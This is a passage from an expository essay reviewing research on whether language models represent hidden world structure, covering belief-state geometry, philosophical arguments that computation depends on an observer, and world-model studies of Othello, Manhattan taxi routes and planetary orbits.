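These add up to 0.756, the chance of "dry" from before. Dividing each by 0.756 gives (0.976, 0.024), so the probability of sun is now 0.976, and the chance of a third "dry" rises to 0.805. After "wet, dry", the same calculation gives only 0.605.

In both cases the last word is "dry", so a predictor that keeps only the last word must output 0.756 both times. A better predictor must retain information from earlier days. One number, the probability that it is sunny, captures everything the earlier words can contribute. Such a probability distribution over hidden states is called a belief state, a term from statistics that doesn't imply that the predictor is convinced of anything.

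| What the predictor uses | Average loss (bits per word) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.000 |
| The last word | 0.802 |
| The last two words | 0.775 |
| The last three words | 0.768 |
| The whole diary so far | just under 0.767 |
| Yesterday's true weather | 0.680 |

No reader of the diary can reach 0.680, because the diarist's mistakes hide the true weather.

But nothing in the diary shows that the hidden variable is weather. A diarist who wrote "dry" in good moods and "wet" in bad ones, with the same probabilities, would produce the same text, and the same number would predict it. So the example supports the claim that good prediction requires tracking the structure of whatever produced the text, but it doesn't explain what would make the number a belief about weather.

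### Belief states in small transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, learn to represent belief states when trained only on next-token prediction. They generated the training data with hidden Markov models, in which, as in the diary, a hidden state changes at random with fixed probabilities and produces visible tokens. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states, each with its own token (A, B or C). At each step, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and produces that state's token with probability 0.85.

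A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. When the researchers computed the correct belief for every possible input, the points formed a fractal. They then trained a four-layer transformer on the letters, without showing it the hidden states, and fitted a linear probe from its activations to the correct beliefs. The activations reproduced the fractal in a two-dimensional plane within the 64-dimensional residual stream.

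The researchers also fitted the probe on only a fifth of the inputs, and the fractal still appeared on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the probe mapped everything to the centre of the triangle. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the loss fell.

In Mess3, a linear calculation can convert beliefs into next-token probabilities and back, so a probe that finds beliefs may only be finding those probabilities. The researchers therefore used a second process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but the model needs it to predict the third. Distances between the decoded states matched distances between correct beliefs closely (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-token probabilities poorly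 (0.31). The probe found the beliefs only when it could read all the layers together.

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) looked for a circuit for updating beliefs in a single-layer transformer, which Shai and colleagues had not tested for in their network. The rule above works through the words in order, but attention handles all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski's group found that attention starts from the long-run average and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, smaller for more distant tokens. For the diary after "dry, dry", this sum would be 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.32 = 1.22, which can't be a probability. The transformer's MLP, which comes after the attention step, bends the result into roughly the correct geometry.

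Their theory also predicted that one attention head (one copy of the attention mechanism) would not be enough for some versions of Mess3. In those versions, a token's influence should alternate between positive and negative with distance, but attention weights can't be negative. The transformer with one head did perform worse, and a second head fixed the problem.

The best evidence that a network uses its belief states comes from an intervention by Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*. They trained a transformer on the joint output of two simulated agents, each reacting to what the other had just done. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs about each agent almost perfectly. They then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief a different history would have produced, and left the other unchanged. The output moved about 98 per cent of the way to the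 correct prediction for the new combination of beliefs. Such edits did not work well on some other processes, so the result may not hold for every kind of data.

### From artificial sequences to ordinary text

The networks in those experiments trained only on the process under study. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary language models do something similar. They gave six open models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they designed for the study. The language models had to work out the rules of the process and its current state from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, and inserting a different belief state into a model generally shifted its predictions to match.

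Those scores somewhat overstate what the models represent. When the researchers used sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before, probes for the full process's beliefs still scored surprisingly well in three of the four families of processes. The probes scored higher on sequences from the full process in most cases, so the models do seem to carry information about more than the last letter. But next-token probabilities are one component of a belief state, and Balcells and colleagues could not determine whether the rest affects later predictions. They had also chosen processes that the models predicted well.

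Text made only of Fs and Qs is very unlike English. Jerpelea (2026) came closer in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* by hiding a known variable in readable prose. While a Gemma model wrote, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated feature directions, arranged in a ring, and moved to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. A small transformer trained on about 100 million tokens of this text partly tracked which direction was active. An ideal observer, who knew the writing model's probabilities, could pick the right direction 76 per cent of the time. A linear probe on the transformer picked it 58 per cent of the time and recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49.

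Jerpelea also trained a control model on text in which the hidden variable jumped to any of the other directions rather than to a neighbour. Its R² on the original text was 0.41, so most of the original model's score came from recognising the traces of each direction, and only the other 0.08 came from modelling how the variable moves. The original model's advantage vanished in passages before the first move, where modelling the ring shouldn't help. This is modest but fairly direct evidence for the argument, since nothing in the small model's training favoured representing the ring except that it helped with prediction.

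With text that people wrote, nobody knows the correct beliefs in advance. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched a larger Gemma model for groups of features that together might encode a distribution over several states, then tested whether the mixture of states predicted the next token better than any single feature in the group. Five of 13 candidates passed at least one of two versions of the test, and none of three random groupings did. Levinson calls this preliminary evidence. The candidates seem to concern things like grammatical role, formality, and whether a passage is in the first or third person. These are hidden states of the text, and a model could track all of them without tracking the things the text describes, such as a lake.

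### How far a predictor can get without the hidden state

The argument is sound for an ideal predictor. If two histories require different predictions and a model makes the same prediction for both, its loss is above the minimum. But real models never reach the minimum, and in the diary a predictor can come within 0.002 bits of it without a running estimate of the weather. It needs only a table with eight rows, one for each combination of the last three words.

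Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found that a small transformer they trained on a three-state hidden Markov model works in much this way. Its attention fell mostly on a few recent tokens, and its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor using the last eight tokens. They also compared 12 open language models with several known algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models, and no single algorithm matched the language models' behaviour throughout.

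This need not contradict the fractals in the triangle. When old evidence quickly loses relevance, a weighted sum of recent tokens approximates the belief state well, and the attention step that Piotrowski and colleagues described is such a sum. The two accounts differ when early text still matters, as when a letter mentions on its first page that the ice has melted and on its tenth that someone is setting out across the lake.

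Defenders of the argument can reply that a lookup table would be too large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table covering every sequence of three tokens would need 1.25 × 10¹⁴ rows, so a language model can't rely on memorisation alone and has to generalise. But it could still generalise through rules simpler than a model of what the text describes, as BERT did when it used shared words to judge entailment.

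Shai and colleagues point out that a full belief state for natural language, or even for a realistic board game, would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model must compress it. One way is to keep a separate belief about each part of the world. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that combined five hidden processes into one stream of tokens. A joint belief about all five would vary in 242 dimensions, and five separate beliefs would vary in 10. The trained transformer used about 11. When the researchers added noise that linked the beliefs, so that tracking them separately lost information, the networks still learned the compact form first. Where the noise was strong, they expanded it later in training.

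How much a model gains by tracking something depends on how often it matters in the training text. In the diary, using the full history instead of the last word lowers the loss by about 0.035 bits per word. If one token in a million came from such diaries, tracking the weather would lower the average loss by about 0.000000035 bits per token. Arithmetic, places and dates matter in far more text, so the argument is stronger for them. But a model could reach a very low average loss without representing something that rarely matters in its training text.

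## The case that zeros and ones exist only for an observer

Researchers who use probes and interventions treat a model's activations as numbers, an assumption that the argument from binary encoding challenges. Anyone who measured the wires in a running chip would find voltages but no digits. Defenders conclude that the digits, and whatever the machine seems to do with them, exist only for people who apply the engineers' rule for reading voltages as 1 and 0.

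### One gate, two functions

*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) uses a logic gate with two inputs and one output to show how much can depend on the rule. The example comes from a 2013 paper Bishop and Nasuto wrote with Spencer and others. The gate's output is at 5 volts if both inputs are, and at 0 volts otherwise. The last two columns show each row in digits, first with 5 volts as 1 and then with 0 volts as 1.

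| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | 5 V counts as 1 | 0 V counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Under the first labelling, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. Under the second, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same gate, physically unchanged, computes OR.

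This freedom to choose labels has limits. There are 2⁴ = 16 functions of two binary inputs, because each function needs an output for each of four input pairs. An engineer who could label each of the gate's three wires separately would have 2³ = 8 labellings, and the gate would compute a different function under each. None of the eight would be "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Exclusive or gives 1 for two input pairs and 0 for the other two, but the gate outputs one voltage for three input pairs and the other voltage for the fourth, and relabelling the wires cannot change that three-to-one split.

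Some circuits compute the same function after an engineer swaps the labels 0 and 1. For example, a circuit whose output always matches at least two of its three inputs computes the majority under either labelling. Bishop and Nasuto accept that more complex systems allow fewer consistent readings, but maintain that the choice of labels always helps determine the function.

### Searle on syntax

The philosopher John Searle, best known for his 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment, made a more general claim about computers. In the thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following rules for matching shapes with other shapes. People outside think he understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle argues in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that programs likewise consist only of formal rules, so running one does not guarantee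 any mental content.

In his Chinese Room argument, Searle assumed that a computer has symbols. He withdrew that assumption in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He explained in The New York Review of Books that the earlier argument showed that meaning is not intrinsic to syntax (the form of symbols and the rules for handling them), while the new one was that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". Alan Turing had defined computation through operations such as printing a 0 or a 1 on a tape. But being a 0 is not a physical property like mass. A state is a 0 only if somebody treats it as one, so Searle concluded that computation also depends on an observer.

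According to Preston's *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, the Chinese Room, if it works, shows that computation is not enough for a mind. The observer-relativity argument would show that calling the brain a computer is incoherent rather than false, because nobody could discover computation in a brain the way a physiologist discovers a pulse.

In *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996), Ronald Endicott criticizes the new argument. He objects, among other things, that some ways of treating a thing are correct, and that this depends partly on the thing. For instance, it is correct to treat the people at an academic conference as adults. Preston replies that choosing labels for voltages is different. Engineers can call the low voltage either 0 or 1, as long as they are consistent.

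But Preston also thinks that "observer-relative" is the wrong term. A computer in an empty room goes on computing, and would do so even if everyone came to believe it was a heater. Whether it computes depends on a designer having assigned digits to its states at some point. Preston compares this with currency. Whether a piece of paper is money depends on what a central bank once decided, but the question still has an objective answer. He calls this property "assignment-dependence".

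This version is easier to defend, but it is a weaker objection to claims about machines. If a designer's past decision settles what a chip computes, then the chips that run language models do compute, whatever anyone now thinks about them. Preston also denies that only physics describes intrinsic properties. A heart pumps blood whether or not anybody treats it as a pump, although "pump" is not a term of physics. So even if physics does not describe computation, that alone does not make computation depend on people.

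### Putnam's stone

According to Bishop and Nasuto, Hilary Putnam did more than any other philosopher to establish the view that mental states are computational states. By 1988 he had turned against it. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality*, he argued that any physical object carries out any given computation over a limited time, under a suitable mapping.

Suppose a computation alternates between two states, A, B, A, B, while a stone warms up in the sun. At four successive moments the stone is in physical states s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, which all differ because its temperature keeps rising. If we define A as "s₁ or s₃" and B as "s₂ or s₄", the stone also goes through A, B, A, B. The same method works for a much longer computation if the stone passes through enough distinct states. Searle similarly claimed that the molecules in the wall behind him were running the word processor WordStar.

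Bishop has turned Putnam's claim into an argument called "Dancing with Pixies". If the right computation were enough for consciousness, and stones carried out every computation, then stones would be conscious. Bishop thinks this is absurd and concludes that computation is not enough for consciousness. Someone could equally conclude that stones don't carry out every computation.

Putnam's claim concerns how many computations an object can carry out, while Searle's observer-relativity argument concerns whether it carries out any unless someone interprets it that way. The two therefore need different replies. Somebody has to tailor the stone's mapping to a particular stretch of time, and the mapping covers only what the stone happened to do then. The gate's labelling takes one line to state and works for every input. A stricter definition of computation could therefore exclude the stone by requiring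 the mapping to respect causal structure. Preston reports that Searle allowed that such a requirement might work but thought it would not affect his main argument. The gate illustrates why, since its AND and OR labellings both meet the requirement.

### Lerchner's argument, step by step

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) uses similar premises to argue that no computation can produce experience. Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, opposes computational functionalism, the view that the right computation produces experience whatever material it runs on.

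He starts from the standard account of implementation. A physical system goes from state p to state p′ while a computation goes from abstract state A to A′. The system implements the computation if a mapping f satisfies

f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′

For a chip that adds 2 and 3, p would be the pattern of voltages assigned to those two numbers, and p′ the pattern when the chip finishes. The chip has added correctly if f assigns 5 to p′.

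Lerchner then asks where A and f exist. The voltages are in the chip, but he takes A to be a concept, and he thinks only a creature with experiences has concepts. A person forms the concept of red by seeing many red things and picking out what they have in common. A clustering program can also find the centre of a group of data points, but he says that without any experience of red, this centre is only a location in a space of numbers. He concludes that f exists in the mind of whoever connects the voltages with concepts, a person he calls the mapmaker.

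This step already assumes much of the conclusion. A functionalist would say that A is just a position in a pattern of possible steps, and that this pattern can exist without experience. The relabelled gate can't settle that disagreement, because it shows only that two patterns fit the same voltages.

Lerchner next distinguishes two processes that people often confuse. A circuit can settle into a stable voltage, such as 5 volts, and return to it after a small disturbance. He calls this discretization and accepts that it is physical. Alphabetization assigns those stable states to a fixed set of symbols, such as 0 and 1, and he thinks only a mapmaker can do that. On his view, the gate has two stable voltages because of its physics, but a mapmaker has to assign which one counts as 1.

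Lerchner illustrates the gap between a chip's physics and its computation with a small change in voltage. In a circuit where anything above 1.8 volts counts as 1, a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event with physical causes, but it does not change the computation. One thing supervenes on another if the first cannot change without a change in the second. Lerchner infers from the example that the causal dynamics of the computation do not supervene on the chip's physics.

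The example doesn't support this conclusion. The physics changes while the computation stays the same, which is compatible with supervenience. The extra 0.1 volts also wouldn't change the next gate's output if nobody were there to label it. Lerchner needs a case in which the computation changes while the physics stays the same, such as the AND/OR gate or what he calls the melody paradox. Suppose a device steps through 1, 2, 3 and 4 volts. If a listener assigns the notes C, D, E and F to these voltages, the device plays a short tune. If she assigns them in reverse order, it plays the tune backwards. A trader could assign four share prices to the same steps. Nothing in the voltages makes one of these assignments more correct than the others.

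Lerchner thinks the argument also applies to neural networks. Each entry in their vectors is a floating-point number, which is one of a finite set of digit strings, even though the vectors may look continuous. The argument would apply to analogue hardware too. A clock's hands move continuously, and they show three o'clock only because people assign times to their angles. So the argument doesn't depend on binary code and would apply to any kind of computer.

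Lerchner's last step is to compare what simulated pain and real pain can cause. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold. If the chip is simulating someone in pain, the pain that its symbols stand for does not make any gate switch, and the machine would behave identically if the symbols stood for nothing. But when a person in pain says "I am in pain", she moves air, which is a physical event. If physical events have only physical causes, and her pain caused her words, then the pain must be physical too. Lerchner concludes that experience depends on what a system is physically made of and what it physically does, so a computer simulating a brain would not have experiences, just as one simulating photosynthesis does not make glucose.

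But neurons also fire when a voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner answers that a creature's concepts consist of physical states of its body, so they can cause things, whereas people attach meanings to a computer's symbols from outside. Relabelling a gate provides no evidence for this claim about organisms.

Even if computation is not enough for experience, it doesn't follow that a computer can't have any. Bishop and Nasuto discuss Chrisley's comparison: driving a McLaren is not enough to win a Grand Prix, but someone driving a McLaren can still win one. Lerchner himself allows that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical constitution. The argument about labels can't settle whether a chip could have the right kind of constitution, because that is a question about physics and experience.

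### The map and the territory

Lerchner says functionalists mistake the map for the territory. Bishop and Nasuto trace this distinction to Alfred Korzybski, who warned in 1933 that people confuse representations with what they represent. The two think the core of Lerchner's argument has a long history. Searle had already observed that a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. In 1986 Terry Winograd, a computer scientist, and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean government minister, argued that a computation gets its meaning from what people use it for. Bishop gives the example that the same program can play chess against a person or control a strip of coloured lights in an art installation.

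The philosopher Luciano Floridi took a more moderate view. He holds that a person can describe one system at several levels of abstraction, such as the physical and the computational, and that each description can be legitimate for its purpose. He leaves open what this implies about the system itself. Bishop and Nasuto side with Lerchner's stronger claim. They also think that consciousness depends on metabolism, because a living thing, unlike a computer, has to maintain itself and so has something at stake. Kanai objects that a mechanism, unlike a map, needs no mapmaker.

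"Map" and "territory" can refer to different things in these arguments. In Lerchner's argument, the territory is the chip and the map is a description of its voltages as digits. In the dispute over language models, the territory is the world, and the map, if there is one, is in the model's activations. A map of a lake is not a lake, but people can understand a lake without having one in their heads. Bishop and Nasuto themselves say that a map captures some structural relations and leaves out others, so a map could still track a lake's structure.

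Searle's point that a simulated storm is not wet doesn't apply to every simulation, since a simulated calculator gives real sums. Experience may be more like wetness, while tracking structure seems more like adding.

### From experience to structure and reference

Almost none of Lerchner's steps apply to tracking structure. A model tracks the season if its internal states vary with the season and this variation guides its predictions. Both conditions concern the physical states p, whose causal powers Lerchner accepts. When researchers replace a winter pattern in the activations with a summer one, they change voltages, and those voltages change the output, even though the meaning "summer" exerts no force of its own. Lerchner grants that neural networks can model complex relational structure, and objects only to taking this as evidence of intrinsic meaning.

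The example of the step from 2.0 to 2.1 volts doesn't carry over any better, because a state can track winter while ignoring small differences in voltage. Alphabetization would matter if the pattern that tracks winter disappeared when the labels changed. But swapping the names of 0 and 1 doesn't change any of the differences between the voltages. Researchers can also test what happens when they change the number format itself.

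The melody paradox does apply to reference. The same voltages can stand for notes or share prices, and a machine can use the same number to predict a diarist's next word whether the diary is about weather or moods. So the pattern inside a machine does not determine what it refers to. But this is Harnad's symbol grounding problem again, and it would arise even if digits were a physical property like mass.

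Lerchner's premise that concepts require experience would set a much stricter standard, but it is doubtful that reference requires experience. A person blind from birth can refer to red when asking whether a traffic light is red.

A causal connection to the world might give symbols their reference without an observer. Lerchner accepts this for robots. He says sensors and motors solve the referential part of the symbol grounding problem, although they don't produce experience. Searle disagreed and, according to Bishop and Nasuto, replied to defenders of robots that a camera would only send more symbols into the Chinese Room, where the man still wouldn't know what any of them meant.

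## What models trained on game moves, taxi routes and orbits represent

Researchers know the rules behind board games, street directions and planetary orbits, so they can work out the true state at every step and compare it with what a network represents. These sources are simpler than ordinary text, where researchers can't list everything a model would have to track. A full world model of a game, a route or an orbit would include both its current state and the rules for how that state changes.

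### The board behind the moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter many squares, and a disc can change colour several times in a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. They took the idea from Toshniwal and colleagues, who had trained language models on chess games. The chess models predicted legal moves with high accuracy, and their predictions suggested that they tracked the board, but Toshniwal's group did not look for a representation of the board inside the networks. Li and colleagues chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those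 of chess, but it still has far too many possible games to memorise.

Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on the board except the four in the middle, which are filled at the start. The tokens' vectors start out random, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to C5, or that there are squares and colours at all. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on games from a collection of about 140,000 played in championships. The move that the network rated most probable was illegal 93.29 per cent of the time before training, 0.01 per cent after training on random games and 5.17 per cent after training on championship games. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another version without any games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

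They then trained probes to determine from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for a network with random weights. A small nonlinear probe got 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer, against about 26 per cent for the random network. The random network's high error rate shows that the nonlinear probe was not simply computing the board from the moves.

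To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues picked a square, such as a white disc on E6, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as black. They repeated the edit at each later layer because the network tended to restore the original colour. Then they compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors (missing or extra moves), compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the edit. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06 errors. These cases are the best evidence in the study because the network could not have memorised which moves follow a board that never occurs.

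The failure of the linear probes depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours", from the view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. A linear probe trained on the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly at its best layer, compared with 75 per cent for one trained on the colour labels.

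Suppose the network holds a number that is positive for "mine" and negative for "yours". A positive number then means a black disc on black's turn and a white disc on white's turn. A probe for black discs would therefore have to reverse the sign on every other move, which amounts to computing "exclusive or", and no weighted sum can do that.

With the right labels, editing the board becomes simple addition. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine" to the residual stream at each layer:

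x′ = x + αp

where x is the activation vector, p is the direction and α sets the strength of the edit. The new predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without the edit. The researchers could also erase a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

Later work has extended these results. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned similar features of the board, and that these features could be matched to the real board without supervision with up to 99 per cent accuracy. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* used sparse autoencoders to find features for a disc's colour and for its stability, a concept connected with long-term planning.

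### Many small rules

Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't update the board after each move, as a person following the game would. Which discs a move flips depends on the discs' current colours, which depend on earlier flips. Doing these updates in order would take one layer per move, or up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight.

In 2024, interpretability researchers found a neuron in Othello-GPT that applies roughly this rule: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and other neurons usually correct the mistake in later layers. It also applies only to those squares, so the network needs a separate rule for the same pattern in the next row. Hundreds of other neurons each respond to patterns that make one particular move legal. The researchers could not rule out that Othello-GPT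 also has a single compact procedure, but their best guess was that it has only a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of independent rules of thumb.

Other researchers have reported something similar for arithmetic in language models. So a model that correctly totals a shop receipt may be combining many rough rules about digits and the sizes of numbers, rather than adding the prices the way children learn at school.

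A network can have both a bag of heuristics and a world model, though critics sometimes treat them as alternatives. The heuristics describe how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board, and the interventions show that it uses that state to predict moves. The heuristics do count against the claim that it has learned the rules of Othello in general form. Someone who knows the rules can apply them in any row or on a larger board, but a heuristic about A4 doesn't apply to other squares.

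Othello-GPT also takes shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the whole board is correct. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may not need the full board. But editing its internal representation of the board in these late positions still changed its predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors.

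### Directions without a street map

Making legal moves almost every time is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions without keeping track of the discs.

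They therefore tested longer continuations. In the game with seven columns, a column with room for ten discs and one with room for twenty allow the same next move, but after ten more discs in each, only the first is full. Their compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. Their distinction test checks whether the model correctly identifies how the allowed continuations differ after two sequences that lead to different states.

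Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers they had trained on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One set of routes used the shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Another used the shortest paths after random changes to street lengths, and a third used random walks. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

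| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The distinction column gives the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the model also distinguished. In the last column, each turn had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by another legal turn, and the model had to continue from there. Without detours, all three models gave valid directions at least 96 per cent of the time, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new pairs of places. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, that model's share of valid routes fell to 69 per cent. The training routes average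 about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of trips would include a detour at that rate. That is close to the 31 per cent of routes that failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a street map from each model's directions. They kept the intersections in their real places and added false streets only when the directions required them. Even the map for the model trained on random walks had streets that pointed the wrong way and crossed over others. Occasional errors can't fully explain this, because when they added errors at the same rate to directions from the real map, the reconstruction stayed much closer to Manhattan.

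We should expect some of the low scores from a good predictor of shortest paths. It would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it would fail the distinction test. It also never encounters detours in training. But it should pass the compression test, because the shortest way from an intersection to a destination doesn't depend on how the taxi reached the intersection. The compression scores of 0.10 and 0.05 therefore show a real failure to treat different histories of the same state alike.

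The variety of the routes seems to have mattered more than their number. The model trained on noisy shortest paths was much larger and had 14 times as many tokens to learn from as the one trained on plain shortest paths, yet it did no better on detours. Similarly, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both tests and kept producing nearly perfect games after detours, while the version trained on championship games did poorly on the tests and failed at once on detours. But the random games were also far more numerous, so the Othello comparison can't separate variety from quantity.

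Predicting further ahead might help a model merge different routes to the same place, but Zhong and colleagues found that it can also strengthen links that are absent from the training data. They trained a simple model on the routes A→C→E and B→D→E. When it had to predict two steps at once, training also strengthened the link from A to D. C and D both lead to E, so the model's updates for one affected the other. To correct this, they added a penalty for differences between the later states the model predicts and those it actually reaches. On artificial street networks, they measured how similar the internal states were for two routes with the same goal and the same next position. The similarity was 0.22 after ordinary training, 0.32 after training to predict four tokens, and 0.38 with the penalty added, which is still well short of a single shared state. They also report improvements on the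 Manhattan routes.

### What a model extends to new data

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) later proposed a test of how a model learns something new. Given the numbers 1, 2 and 4, one learner might continue with 8 and another with 7. Both answers fit the data, and the learners' choices reflect their inductive bias, the tendency to extend limited data in a particular way. If a model has learned Othello boards, it should extend a few new training examples according to the board.

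To test this, the researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that every sequence of moves leading to the same board had the same label. They fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled examples, let it label new sequences, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. They then measured

respecting state = P(same label | same board)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same label | different boards)

and rescaled both so that guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1. A model that labels everything 1 respects state perfectly but does not distinguish it at all.

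A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello didn't help on this test. The trained model tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the model contained useful information about the board. When the researchers fine-tuned it on a larger task, predicting whether black or white had more discs, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for a transformer with no earlier training. So a model can have information about the board without that information determining how it generalizes from a few arbitrary labels.

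For the paper's best-known result, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planet had not moved.

They then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation,

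F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. When the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. After fine-tuning on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger test, the researchers used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of the model's predictions, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The method recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

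A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the force on the planet can't be inferred from its orbit alone. The researchers allowed for this by including two true forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so the model mainly had to work out how the force changes with distance. The strange formulas need not be laws that the network contains, because symbolic regression returns the best-scoring formula even if the predictions follow no simple formula. The five results show mainly that the predictions did not follow Newton's law.

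The paper also includes a small test of three language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions of the force at the other positions were poor. Their training text contains many statements of Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied.

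### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

It is possible to predict a planet's position without knowing what force acts on it. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses in the early 17th century, and someone who fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions can continue the curve. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argue that the orbit model failed to find Newton's law because of how its designers presented the data.

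One problem was that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, with a random vector at the start of training. The model therefore had to learn which intervals were close together, and Liu's group found that it had done so only partly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained token vectors with an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A model with such poor information about positions can't accurately compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

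In smaller experiments, Liu and colleagues found that the probe's remaining error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of intervals. By this formula, doubling the number of intervals requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the error the same. They then gave the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This made small errors build up from step to step, but adding noise to the training inputs largely fixed that.

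The other problem was the amount of context. Newton's law lets us compute a planet's next position from its last two positions and the force at the current one:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²

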